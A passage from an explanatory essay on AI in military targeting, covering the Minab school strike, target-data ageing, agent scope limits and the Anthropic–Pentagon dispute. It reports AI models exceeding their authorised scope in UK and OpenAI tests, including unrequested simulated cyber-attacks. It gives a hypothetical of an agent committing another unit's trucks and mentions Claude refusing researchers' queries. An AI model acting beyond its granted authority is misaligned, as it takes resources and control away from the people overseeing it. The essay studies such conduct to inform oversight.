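The easiest remedy is to show the source and date of each fact. The warehouse entry should show "last checked seven years ago" next to the building's name and link to the original image. Reviewers need this more than they need an explanation from the machine. Executive Gov's *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment* describes recent work on putting competing companies' tools into one government-owned system. That system would be a sensible place to require dates in a common format.

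Explanations can also lead reviewers to trust an AI's recommendation when they shouldn't. An airman told the Air Force that its AI usually explained why it ranked options as it did, Executive Gov reports. This helps an officer challenge the ranking, but a persuasive explanation may still rest on an old photograph. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review which found that the designs that best reduce automation bias make people verify outputs independently, and that explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust.

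A headquarters can also have reviewers judge the evidence before they see the machine's answer. An analyst would look at the image of the warehouse and write down what it shows, and only then learn that the software calls it military storage. Both aircraft experiments used this order, so their error rates come from people who had already committed to an answer. But neither experiment had a comparison group that saw the AI's answer first, so they don't measure how much the order helps. Reviewing in this order also takes longer, so it suits strikes better than fuel requests.

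A bill in the US House would require another form of independence. The Human Authority over Autonomous Weapons Act, which two Democrats and a Republican introduced in July 2026, would have commanders verify AI-generated targets with a non-AI source, according to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026). This is a good idea because a second model may repeat the first one's mistake. But such a source will be hard to find once AI sorts most drone video and translates most intercepted calls. A sensible reading of the bill would accept an image that AI had found, as long as a person examined the image itself.

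Planting known errors is the most direct way to measure how well a review catches them. Airport security does this by projecting images of fictitious weapons onto X-ray screens to see whether the screeners notice. A headquarters could put 20 false entries, with errors such as wrong dates, swapped coordinates or a hospital labelled as a barracks, among 300 real recommendations. Reviewers who catch 18 are probably doing their job, but if they catch only 6, their approval gives little assurance that a recommendation is correct.

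A sample of 20 planted errors is small, and catching 18 of them is consistent with a true detection rate from about 68 to 99 per cent. The planted errors have to resemble the software's real ones, or reviewers will learn to spot only the fakes. Most importantly, the system must automatically block every planted entry from becoming an order, even if the reviewer approves it. Planting errors might counter the complacency that Lyell and Coiera found, because reviewers would know that every batch contained something wrong. Neither the aircraft experiments nor the published DASH results include a test of this.

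A second reader helps only if the two readers make different mistakes. If each misses 20 per cent of errors and their misses are unrelated, together they will miss 4 per cent. If both read the same AI summary, they may well miss the same errors, and together they could still miss close to 20 per cent. The second reader should therefore start from the original evidence without knowing the first reader's verdict. Double reading also halves the time for each reading, so the four reviewers would have 4 minutes per reading with 300 recommendations, or 24 seconds with 3,000.

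All of these remedies take time, so limiting the volume of recommendations matters most. The software can hold back new recommendations when its reviewers have a full queue, though some valid targets will then wait and a few may escape. Someone must also decide which recommendations reviewers see first. If the order depends on the software's own confidence score, reviewers may never see the doubtful cases that most need human review.

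### AI as a checker

Human reviewers made mistakes long before AI arrived. In 1988, the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification and acted on their own mistaken judgement. A rule that always put human judgement above the machine's output would not have saved the passengers.

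DASH-3 also gives some support for using AI to check plans. People often forgot or misremembered the briefing material under pressure, and only 48 per cent of their plans were viable. Ohlund remarked that "the computer does not forget". Software that can store 20 pages of weapon ranges and fuel limits could presumably check an officer's plan against them and flag an aircraft that lacks the fuel to get home. This is an inference, because DASH-3 tested planning, and a tool that writes good plans may be poor at finding faults in other people's.

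The most promising use of software is for tedious, exact comparisons. It can check all 3,000 recommendations for whether every coordinate lies inside the unit's boundary, whether a building is on the no-strike list, and whether anyone has looked at the building in the past month. If it sent back 2,400 of them for missing or outdated evidence, the four reviewers would have 4 minutes for each of the remaining 600 instead of 48 seconds.

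An AI checker should be able to object to a recommendation but not to approve one, because a false approval may discourage the human reviewer from looking at all, while a false objection wastes only a few minutes. The checker should use different data or methods from the system that wrote the recommendation. The headquarters should plant errors to test the checker too, because reviewers will come to assume that a recommendation is sound when the checker doesn't object.

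## When information is too old to act on

Data currency is whether information still describes the world when someone acts on it. Currency is different from age, since a forty-year-old map of a mountain is usually still good enough, while an hour-old report may give the position of a missile launcher that has since moved.

A record can be accurate when somebody makes it and go out of date later. If an analyst correctly labels a building as a barracks and the army then hands it over to the town, the label becomes wrong even though nobody changed it. A check for typing errors or bad coordinates will not catch this kind of error.

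Transmission delay is the time a report takes to reach its user. A sighting that spends 40 minutes in a message queue is 40 minutes old when it appears on a screen, even if the screen marks it as new.

Whether a plan is current depends more on the age of the records and images staff give a language model than on when the model's training data end. A model trained up to last month will still give an outdated answer if staff give it a ten-year-old target record. The training date matters mainly when the model fills a gap from memory, for example by naming the unit that used to occupy a base, because staff then receive the fact without a date.

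### How fused data hide their age

Planning software combines information from many sources on one screen. According to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources through Maven in 2024. Maven marks possible targets in live video with a yellow box. Suppose a box appears around a building with the label "naval facility", and the label comes from a record made in 2012. The reason for striking the building is then fourteen years old, even though the video is live.

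An assessment is therefore as old as its oldest essential input. To test whether an input is essential, staff can remove it and see whether the conclusion still holds. The 2012 record is not essential if a recent intercepted call independently shows that the navy uses the building. But if the newer sources show only that the building exists, the whole case for striking it depends on that record.

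Agreement between sources can also hide how old information is. The Pentagon, in its April 2026 targeting doctrine as quoted by NDTV, expects AI to compare target data from several platforms "to corroborate veracity". That helps if each platform observed the target separately, but three databases that copied the same entry will agree however old it is. Annett and Giordano (2026), in *Losing the Loop*, warn that AI-supported decisions can come to depend on the systems' own outputs instead of conditions that someone has verified independently. For example, one AI agent might summarise the 2012 record on Monday, and on Friday another might treat that summary as a four-day-old report.

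### The strike on the school in Minab

On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the American campaign against Iran, US missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School in the southern town of Minab. Two Tomahawk cruise missiles struck the two-storey building and its grounds, according to a Bloomberg investigation carried by the Los Angeles Times, *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). The Associated Press (2026) refers more cautiously to at least one US missile.

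The school stood beside a naval base of Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, on land that was once part of the base. Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school* reports that satellite images show a single compound in 2013 but a fence and a separate school entrance by 2016. An image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings on the ground.

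There is no agreed count of the dead. *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms* (DeCamp, 2026), an article for the anti-war site Antiwar.com, gives the count of 156 that Minab's prosecutor announced in early April: 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a clinic technician and a teacher's unborn child. The prosecutor's list includes 73 boys among the pupils, although many reports call the school a girls' school.

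Amnesty International also gives 156 dead, including 120 children, though its figures may come from the prosecutor's count. Iranian state media reported 168 children and 14 teachers killed. Bloomberg reported nearly 200 dead in June, but its September investigation gave more than 150, including at least 123 children. The prosecutor's count is the most detailed, but it comes from a government at war with the United States.

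### The age of the target data

Reports differ on how old the target data were. *U.S. analyst's missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (2026), a Bloomberg story in the Los Angeles Times, cites the New York Times' claim that targeting officials used imagery seven years out of date. *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran* (Aydogan, 2026) cites a CNN report that much of the intelligence behind the opening targets was more than ten years old, including data on the base beside the school. Both claims can be true if the imagery was newer than the label attached to it.

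In that case, the old picture can't fully explain the error, because an image from 2019 would already have shown the fence, the entrance and the playground. An intelligence analyst noticed changes at the site that year but recorded them in a tool that had no link to the official target database. Others reviewed the building several more times in the following years, but no one corrected the database, so the label still described the site as it was before the fence went up.

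The database made this more likely. The Pentagon created it in the 1980s, and people often update it by hand. Its replacement is years behind schedule. In the mid-2010s, some of the target data for Syria was 10 or 20 years old.

### What the investigation has found

Admiral Brad Cooper, Centcom's commander, appointed an Air Force general from outside the command to investigate. O'Connor (2026) reports in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that Centcom received the findings in April, but the Pentagon had not released them by late November. The public account comes from officials who spoke anonymously, so it may be incomplete or slanted.

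Officials involved in the investigation told Bloomberg, in a report published in the Los Angeles Times, that an accumulation of small failures led to the strike. The administration wanted an overwhelming first assault, and US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, which left less time to check each one. The intelligence was outdated, and some staff relied too heavily on AI. The Pentagon had also cut Centcom's civilian-harm team from ten people to one, and no one on the team reviewed the site. It is unclear whether a review would have caught the error.

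CNN's sources made the more serious allegation that the targeting systems had flagged some Iranian records as old and in need of checking, and that senior commanders approved targets anyway. Two of the sources gave "expediency" as the reason. Straight Arrow News reports that US officials neither confirmed nor denied this.

The Pentagon says the investigation is still under way. An official quoted in a CNN report carried by KEYT said it needed more time because the failures went back years and involved several layers. But The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reports that the defence secretary's advisers planned to withhold the report until after the elections at the earliest. A House bill would give the Armed Services Committee the final report within 30 days of its completion, but that period would not begin while the Pentagon says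 the report is unfinished.

The United States has not publicly accepted responsibility. In September, a UN fact-finding mission concluded that the country had failed in its legal duty to verify the target and that there were reasonable grounds to consider the strike a war crime.

### The role of AI

The public evidence supports some claims about AI's role in the strike much better than others.

| Claim | Status |
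|---|---|
| US forces used Maven to prepare strikes in the campaign | Established: Pentagon officials have said so publicly |
| Staff fed the Minab record into Maven, and the site emerged as a recommended first-day target | People involved in the investigation say so, but the Pentagon has not confirmed it |
| Some Centcom staff relied too much on Maven and expected it to flag old data | Officials involved in the investigation say so, but the Pentagon has not confirmed it |
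| A fault in Maven contributed to the strike | Palantir, which makes Maven, says there is no evidence of one |
| A language model selected the school | Unknown: early reports suggested it, and later ones doubt it |

The last claim comes partly from reports about the campaign as a whole. Kane and Chaudhry (2026) write in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* that Centcom used Claude through Maven to generate and prioritise roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. That doesn't establish what, if anything, Claude did with this record. heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* reports that a chatbot of this kind apparently played no decisive part in choosing the school.

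The wrong label seems to have existed before any AI handled it. Czerwiński's *Atak na szkołę w Iranie. Nowe informacje ze śledztwa* relays a New York Times account of the preliminary findings, in which Defense Intelligence Agency target codes marked the school as a military target. Investigators thought human error was the probable cause. The same view appears in the title of Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*.

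Human error and over-reliance on AI can both be part of the explanation. An officer who skips a check because he thinks the software has done it makes a human error, but one he might not have made without the software. Palantir says it is not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying deficiencies in the intelligence. If some staff believed that Maven identified such deficiencies, nobody may have been checking how old the label was at that stage.

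### An illustrative ageing model

A simple model shows how quickly different facts go out of date. It is illustrative, and its rates are invented. Suppose a site changes use at a constant rate *r*. The chance that it has changed after time *t* is then

1 − exp(−*rt*).

If 2 per cent of records become wrong each year, a ten-year-old record has an 18 per cent chance of being wrong. To keep that chance below 1 per cent, the record must be less than about six months old. If a mobile launcher has about a 10 per cent chance of moving in any hour, a report of its position reaches the same 1 per cent limit after about six minutes.

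CNN reported that before the war, analysts updated mobile and higher-threat sites first and left many fixed ones for later. That order makes sense because launchers move far more often than buildings change use. But at these rates, a ten-year-old building record is as likely to be wrong as a two-hour-old launcher sighting, which few officers would fire on without looking again.

In the model, a ten-minute-old launcher position has a 1.7 per cent chance of being wrong, while a month-old building record has a 0.2 per cent chance. When a plan combines different kinds of facts, staff should therefore refine the rule about the oldest essential input by comparing each fact's age with how fast that kind of fact changes.

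A 1 per cent limit is less strict than it sounds. If each of 1,000 buildings on a list has a 1 per cent chance of having changed use, about ten will have changed. Some will have become empty lots or different military sites, but one may be a school.

The model assumes that the record was right to begin with and that the rate stays constant. In a war, however, people turn schools into shelters and armies move into warehouses. If the rate rises tenfold, the six-month limit falls to about 18 days. The model also treats every change as equally bad and does not account for an enemy who moves a launcher because he knows someone has seen it. It also assumes that a fresh look corrects the record, which did not happen in Minab.

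Nobody appears to have published real figures for how quickly target records go out of date, but an intelligence agency could estimate the rate by rechecking a random sample. If 200 building records were all correct when made and 19 were wrong five years later, the rate would be about 2 per cent a year.

### Maximum ages, dates and a second check

A headquarters could set a maximum age for each kind of fact, depending on how fast it changes and how much harm an error would do. The ages below use the same 1 per cent limit and additional invented rates.

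| Fact | Rate of change | Maximum age |
|---|---|---|
| Use of a building in peacetime | 2 per cent a year | 6 months |
| Use of a building in wartime | 20 per cent a year | 18 days |
| Whether a bridge under air attack is still open | 1 per cent a day | 1 day |
| Position of a mobile launcher | 0.1 an hour | 6 minutes |

A maximum age works only if every input shows the date when someone last observed the fact. Uploading a file again or correcting its spelling must not reset that date. A building's entry needs separate dates for its existence and its use, since a new photograph may confirm only that the building exists. If the Minab entry had shown a 2026 image beside a label from before 2016, a reviewer would have had an obvious reason to ask about the label.

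Staff also need to check again at release, because the information in a plan keeps ageing after they draft it. In the 72-hour air tasking cycle, target development ends 36 hours before flying starts. A building is very unlikely to change use in that time, but the launcher in the model has a 97 per cent chance of having moved. The second check on a building is mainly to find out who is inside. The Minab strike, for example, took place on a Saturday, which is a school day in Iran.

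American targeting doctrine has two checks that resemble these rules. Vetting assesses whether the intelligence behind a target is accurate, and validation assesses whether striking it would serve the commander's objectives and comply with the law. The Los Angeles Times reports that the April 2026 doctrine describes vetting as an "optional process" that a commander may start once the target list exists. Vetting includes reviewing new imagery and any disagreement about what a target is. A former senior intelligence official called it "unthinkable" to skip vetting for the opening day of a campaign. Centcom vetted targets before the war, but the investigation has raised questions about whether commanders followed the procedure.

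Vetting could have caught the Minab error, but a commander can leave it out, and the published accounts of the doctrine mention no maximum age for a target record.

The legal duty to cancel or suspend an attack that turns out to be unlawful is also a form of revalidation, but it depends on somebody learning something new. A maximum age for information would require a fresh look at a site because the latest information about it is years old.

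The obvious objection to requiring recent information is the amount of work it would take. Starting in 2017, US intelligence agencies took more than a year to update critical information on several thousand targets in North Korea. Keeping 5,000 building records less than six months old would take at least 10,000 checks a year, or about 27 a day.

Applying the limit only to targets that a headquarters is about to strike would take much less work. If each check takes eight minutes, fourteen analysts working ten-hour days could check 1,000 buildings in one day, provided that recent images exist. A force under attack may not have a day, but the United States chose when to start its campaign against Iran, so it had a better chance than most to check fixed sites beforehand.

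### The warehouse

In the invented example, the agent's strike list includes a warehouse last checked seven years ago. If the chance of a change in use is 2 per cent a year, there is a 13 per cent chance that the warehouse's use has changed since then. The record is fourteen times as old as the six-month limit allows, so the warehouse should not be put forward as a target until someone has checked it again, however confident the agent is.

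While the commander is out of reach, an analyst could start with the latest archived image. If it shows a playground or an empty lot, the warehouse comes off the list. A plain roof with lorries outside would be much less conclusive, because the claim that the army stores supplies there would still be seven years old. The analyst would need newer evidence of who uses the building, such as a recent report of military deliveries.

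If the analyst finds such a report from the day before, the staff can present the warehouse to the commander at 06:40, along with the report's date. If the strike is planned for the evening, they should check again before the commander releases the order, in case families have taken shelter there during the day.

A report that the neighbouring division's trucks were idle at 05:00 may also be out of date by the time either commander agrees to anything.

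### Faster errors and better checks

AI can spread old data faster. Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that civilian casualties "often came from false assumptions that go unchallenged". In his view, AI that simply copies existing military tasks can speed up this kind of error. According to Bloomberg's report in the Los Angeles Times, staff took hours to prepare lists of proposed targets in past conflicts, but before the attack on Iran, Maven condensed much of this work into several minutes. Staff who handle a record for longer have more chances to notice its date, though slower work did not guarantee accuracy, since earlier reviewers had years to correct the Minab record.

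AI can also catch old data if a headquarters extends its automated checks to recent images and public maps. Semafor reports that a fair amount of public information showed a school at the Minab site, so even a simple map check might well have flagged the school. Palantir has since added a function to Maven that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies. A person familiar with the work says it has already caught some anomalies. It is hard to say how much the function helps without figures for false alarms and missed errors.

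Public maps can also be out of date, and an enemy could label an ammunition depot as a school. If a map conflicts with a target record, the record should therefore go to a person, who can look for other evidence before deciding whether to keep the target.

If, as CNN reported, the targeting systems already warned that records were old, then faster software does not fully explain the strike, and adding more warnings might not have prevented it. A warning is more likely to work if it blocks the target until a named person has examined recent evidence, and if any commander who overrides it must record why. Lewis says militaries rarely ask for features in AI tools that would prevent civilian harm, so they don't get them.

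## What an agent is authorised to do, and who sets its limits

An agent's scope is the set of limits on its task's purpose, area, time, data and tools, and on its authority over other people's resources. The agent has to stay within all six limits at once.

The table applies the six limits to the resupply task in the invented example. It assumes that the commander has approved a plan and lets the agent manage the trucks. Each action in the right-hand column breaks exactly one limit.

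| Part of scope | Limit the headquarters might set | Action that exceeds only this limit |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Resupply two artillery units | Using spare space on the trucks to move a field kitchen |
| Area | Roads inside the division's boundary | Sending a convoy along a shorter road outside it |
| Time | Until 06:00 tomorrow | Rerouting trucks at 07:00 because one delivery is late |
| Data | Supply records and the shared map | Reading medical files to see which drivers are fit |
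| Tools | The planning and transport systems | Sending the schedule from an officer's email account |
| Authority | The division's own trucks | Booking the neighbouring division's trucks |

The agent may propose borrowing the neighbouring division's trucks, because a proposal leaves them where they are, but it may not commit them. Its own commander has no power to commit them, and nobody can give an agent more authority than they hold themselves. This limit applies even if the trucks suit the task, are parked inside the boundary and are free all day, and even if the agent found them in a database it may read and has a booking tool that works for both divisions.

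A temporary reservation is a harder case. Suppose the agent holds the trucks for 20 minutes while it waits for an answer. The hold lapses by itself, so it looks like part of a proposal, but the neighbouring division can't use its trucks in the meantime. If that division needs them for casualties ten minutes into the hold, the agent has already done harm.

Ordinary access controls can enforce most of these limits. A headquarters can set an expiry time, block a file or remove a tool, and a booking system can reject requests from outside the division that owns the trucks. Purpose is much harder to enforce, because an order for ten trucks looks the same whatever they are for. Purpose can also conflict with the other limits. If only the borrowed trucks can reach the guns in time, an agent has to exceed its authority to complete its task, and it will do so if it puts the task first.

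### Commander's intent

Human subordinates face the same conflict between the purpose of an order and its wording. Commander's intent is a short statement of the purpose of an operation and the situation it should end in. Subordinates receive it with their orders so that they can still act sensibly when the orders no longer fit the circumstances.

For example, a battalion has orders to hold a bridge until 18:00 to keep the enemy from crossing a river. At 15:00 the enemy starts crossing at a ford upstream. If the battalion commander stays at the bridge, he obeys the order but defeats its purpose. Moving most of his troops to the ford would depart from the order's wording but do what his superior wanted.

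American forces call this way of leading mission command. Armies accept it because the superior cannot foresee every situation, the radio may be down and the officer on the spot knows more. The officer has to report what he did, as the US Army's 1940 manual required, and answer for it afterwards. His superior's intent does not give him command of anyone else's troops. He can ask a neighbouring unit for trucks, but if he seizes them in an emergency, he should expect to have to explain why.

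### Whether agents should have the same latitude

Nichols, writing in August 2026, wants the Pentagon to treat agents as subordinates and command them by intent. He runs dozens of agents on computers in his basement, with a mission to buy underpriced AI hardware before resellers do. They work around the clock, even when he is unreachable. He proposes that the military put agents under human commanders, qualify them on real missions and run them on models that units control. Commanders would learn to trust them by observing how they perform when cut off.

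There is a good case for giving an agent some latitude, because one that follows its orders to the letter can also do damage, such as by sending a convoy to a bridge that has collapsed. If nobody can reach the commander for 40 minutes, an agent without latitude can only wait or carry on with a plan that may no longer work. An enemy who can jam radios will try to make such gaps longer. A headquarters can also run an agent through thousands of simulated missions, which it could never do with a new lieutenant.

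Nichols's own evidence is weak, since a bad decision in his basement costs him only money. He also cites results from METR, a nonprofit that measures which tasks AI systems can complete. Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, solved a 30-hour robotics task in all six attempts but failed twice at a ten-second task that a model three years older had solved. Nichols concludes that commanders should qualify agents task by task. But latitude matters most in situations that nobody foresaw, and an agent cannot have qualified for those. A commander can reasonably infer that a human officer who does the hard task well will manage the easy one.

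Scale AI, which sells such agents, makes a similar case. Tadross and Jonker want commanders to move from being "in the loop", where they manually review every data packet, to being "on the loop", where they set strategic intent and orchestrate the software. Their description of "in the loop" is too narrow, because a commander can leave the data to software and still decide which orders go out. They promise testing to make sure that agents respect rules of engagement. But in one system they describe, a crude sensor would instantly task a better one to investigate anything odd. If the better sensor belongs to another unit, the agent would commit that unit's resource, even if doing so serves the commander's intent.

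The case against giving an agent latitude depends partly on whether it understands intent. A headquarters needs to know whether the agent departs from its orders when a competent officer would, and in the same way. It could test this, without settling what understanding is, by giving both the same situations. Such tests would still miss a good deal. Statements of intent can be short because commanders and their officers share years of training and much unwritten knowledge. An officer told to resupply the guns by any means knows that this does not include taking the ambulances. An agent may know this too, but the commander might not find out until it acts.

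An agent also can't answer for its choice, the point made in the argument from accountability. Nichols concedes this and writes that commanders must therefore own every authority and risk.

Narrower latitude avoids much of this trouble. An agent could use the commander's intent to choose freely among methods that stay within all six limits, such as taking another road or loading the trucks in a different order. If the intent seemed to call for going past a limit, the agent would propose doing so and leave the decision to a person. Deferring to a person will sometimes lose time that a good officer would have saved, and occasionally it will lose a battle for the crossing. Whether those losses are acceptable depends on how reliably agents stay within their limits when they have some freedom.

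### Agents that exceeded their scope in 2026

In September, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, reported results from trials of a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra (The Next Web, *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests*, 2026). The model completed an unrequested cyber-attack on targets outside its scope in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

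These were fully simulated cyber tests with some of OpenAI's safeguards switched off, so they don't predict how often a military planning agent would take someone else's trucks. The comparison between the two models is also ambiguous, because completing an attack takes skill as well as a tendency to leave the assigned scope. The newer model may have left its scope no more often than the older one, but succeeded more often when it did.

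According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), OpenAI found a similar problem in its own tests of a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which did not reliably stay within its authorised scope. OpenAI shelved the model's October public release. Holding back a finished model means giving up revenue, so the company presumably took the failures seriously. The report does not establish how often they happened, and these were not tests of military planning either.

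The two cases show that a capable agent may exceed a stated limit. A headquarters should therefore enforce limits through permissions wherever it can. The cases also weaken the argument for giving agents broad latitude. If an agent is allowed to depart from its instructions to serve the commander's intent, an officer who sees it do something unexpected can't easily tell whether it is using that latitude or has gone outside its scope.

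### What Memorandum 11 requires

A commander, the developer and a legislature can all limit what an agent does. The developer trains it to refuse some requests and writes terms that forbid some uses, and a legislature can ban a use altogether. National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, which President Trump signed on 5 June 2026, mainly addresses the balance between the government and the developer in setting these limits.

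In the memorandum, the White House defines the chain of command as "the properly designated succession of individuals" through which authority, direction and control pass. An agent isn't an individual in the ordinary sense, so under this definition it can carry out a commander's decision but has no place in the chain.

The memorandum also requires military AI to be controllable, meaning that someone can "monitor the operation and outcomes of a system and take corrective action as needed". This is a weak limit on an agent's scope, because a headquarters could meet the requirement by watching an agent book the neighbouring division's trucks and then cancelling the booking. The memorandum also requires steerability, the ability to shape a system's internal behaviour towards given objectives. Developers do much of that shaping in training, so the government depends on them to meet this requirement.

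The policy says no company or adversary may have the capability to "prevent use of, disable or degrade, or materially modify" a system that US forces depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. The clause covers the capability itself, so it applies even to a vendor that has never used it. The Next Web's *Trump signs memo putting ‘most advanced AI’ into military hands* interprets the clause as barring a company from withdrawing a deployed model on its own, even over safety concerns. This protects a headquarters from losing its planning software during an operation, but a developer that discovered after deployment that its model was exceeding its scope would need permission to withdraw it.

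It is less clear whether a refusal the developer trained into a model counts as a capability to prevent use. If it does, the clause also applies to how companies build their models. The memorandum directs agencies, as far as the law permits, to end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate its policies, though agencies may grant waivers of up to a year. The law firm Crowell & Moring expects the policies to become contract requirements, according to its note *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026).

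The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* observes that the memorandum places accountability for AI in the military chain of command rather than with outside regulators. The memorandum's sentence on commanders' accountability is fairly narrow, since it covers obligations on free speech, ideological bias, surveillance and privacy. Even on those subjects, the privacy group EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) dismisses the memorandum's promise to respect constitutional rights as lip service.

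### Anthropic's position

The memorandum followed a dispute over this question. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth directed the Pentagon to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which draws on a court opinion. Anthropic allowed wide military use of its Claude models but prohibited their use for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Hegseth gave the company until 27 February to drop these exceptions, and it refused on 26 February.

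In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), accepted that military decisions belong to the Pentagon and not to companies, but he defended each exception. He argued that current models are too unreliable for weapons that select and engage targets with no human involved, though he allowed that such weapons may one day prove critical. He said Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon to make them more reliable. On surveillance, he argued that the law has not kept up with AI. The government can already buy records of Americans' movements without a warrant, and AI could assemble them into a picture of anyone's life.

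The reliability argument is strong because a developer may know better than its customers where its product fails. An aircraft manufacturer can set a maximum speed without taking command of the air force, and deleting that limit from the manual wouldn't change what the aircraft can do. The surveillance argument is different because it would apply even if Claude worked perfectly. On surveillance, Anthropic was asking for more than the law required. A seller may do that, but Anthropic's knowledge of the software gives it no special standing to decide the matter for the country.

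### The Pentagon's position

According to WFMD, a Maryland radio station, Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said in February that the department had no interest in either of the disputed uses: mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, and autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. The two sides were therefore arguing mostly about who decides which uses are allowed.

The Pentagon's best argument is about democratic accountability. Voters choose the President and Congress, and courts can review what the government does, while a company's executives answer mainly to its owners and can change its terms. Someone also has to interpret phrases such as "fully autonomous", and if the company does, a commander may not know until a new air defence plan is under way whether the company will treat it as a breach. Writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank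 close to Trump, Thayer (2026) makes a version of this case in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but argues that a vendor on which missions depend creates operational uncertainty if it reserves control over lawful uses.

The government had some evidence for this concern. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), another law firm's note, reports that Claude declined to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and that Anthropic had claimed a possible operation would breach its terms of use. That claim is hard to reconcile with Amodei's statement that the company had never objected to particular operations, unless he saw it as only explaining the contract. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports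 that Anthropic later resolved Claude's refusals.

Officials have also described the restrictions more broadly than the court did. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, as telling CNBC in November that Anthropic's terms rule out battlefield management and weapons development. Amodei's February statement had listed operational planning among the Pentagon's existing uses of Claude.

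### What other companies accepted

OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon at the end of February and published parts of it in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026). The contract permits use for all lawful purposes and bars the Pentagon from using OpenAI's models to independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. Axios reported the same month that xAI had accepted an "all lawful use" standard for classified work.

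Unlike Anthropic's weapons clause, OpenAI's requires human control only where the government's own rules require it. OpenAI said that the contract refers to the rules as they stood at signing, so the pending update to Directive 3000.09 should not loosen it. The company also kept control of its safety software, so a commander's request might still be refused even when the contract allows it.

### The courts and the state of the dispute

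On 3 March, Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws, rather than simply choosing another supplier. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes a ban on defence contractors doing any business with the company, even business unrelated to the military.

On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin ruled that one Pentagon designation of Anthropic as a supply risk was illegal. According to MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal*, she held that the Pentagon was free to choose its AI vendor but had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its criticism. She also found that the company had no backdoor access to models in national security systems, and noted that Hegseth, days before labelling it a risk, had proposed compelling it to supply its technology.

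On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation, two to one. The majority held that this law does not require a bad motive and that the question depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer report that the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate its government model after deployment. The court found it enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory push updates.

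Much the same is true of any company that trains a model and updates it for the Pentagon, including those that accepted "any lawful use". The majority's reasoning therefore gives the government broad discretion. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reports Anthropic's argument that this reasoning gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. Neither court decided who should set the limits on military AI.

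Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive since 2018 (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). The court does not appear to have decided on the request by early December, so the Pentagon can still exclude Claude from its systems and from contractors' work for it.

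Michael said in November that the Pentagon was not using Claude for war activities, although it had used Anthropic's models in the Iran campaign after the talks collapsed. The exclusion does not cover the rest of the government. On 1 December Anthropic gave vetted US public-sector security teams access to a newer cyber model, according to unwire.hk's *Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞* (2026).

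### Commander, legislature or developer

Congress is the best place to ban a whole class of uses, because its laws are public and bind every vendor and commander. *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*, from the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, urges it to put such limits into the defence bill for fiscal 2027. Greenberg Traurig reports that Democrats won both chambers in November and take control on 3 January, so if that bill fails, committees they lead will write its successor. But legislation is slow, and no law can specify which roads a convoy may use tonight. The commander has to set those limits, within the law and his own authority.

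Developers have a good claim to set conditions before they sign a contract, and to refuse to sign. They should also have to disclose what their tests found, since a commander who doesn't know that a model tends to exceed its scope can't set sensible limits for it. They have a weaker claim to change the limits once a headquarters has built its plans around the model. Even then, a developer that finds a dangerous fault needs a quick way to warn users and get the model withdrawn.

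Nichols's proposal to run agents on models that units control would largely remove the vendor's power to interfere. The unit would then have to find the model's faults itself, and few units have anyone who could do the kind of testing that led OpenAI to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra.

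## When an agent must stop, and whom it must tell

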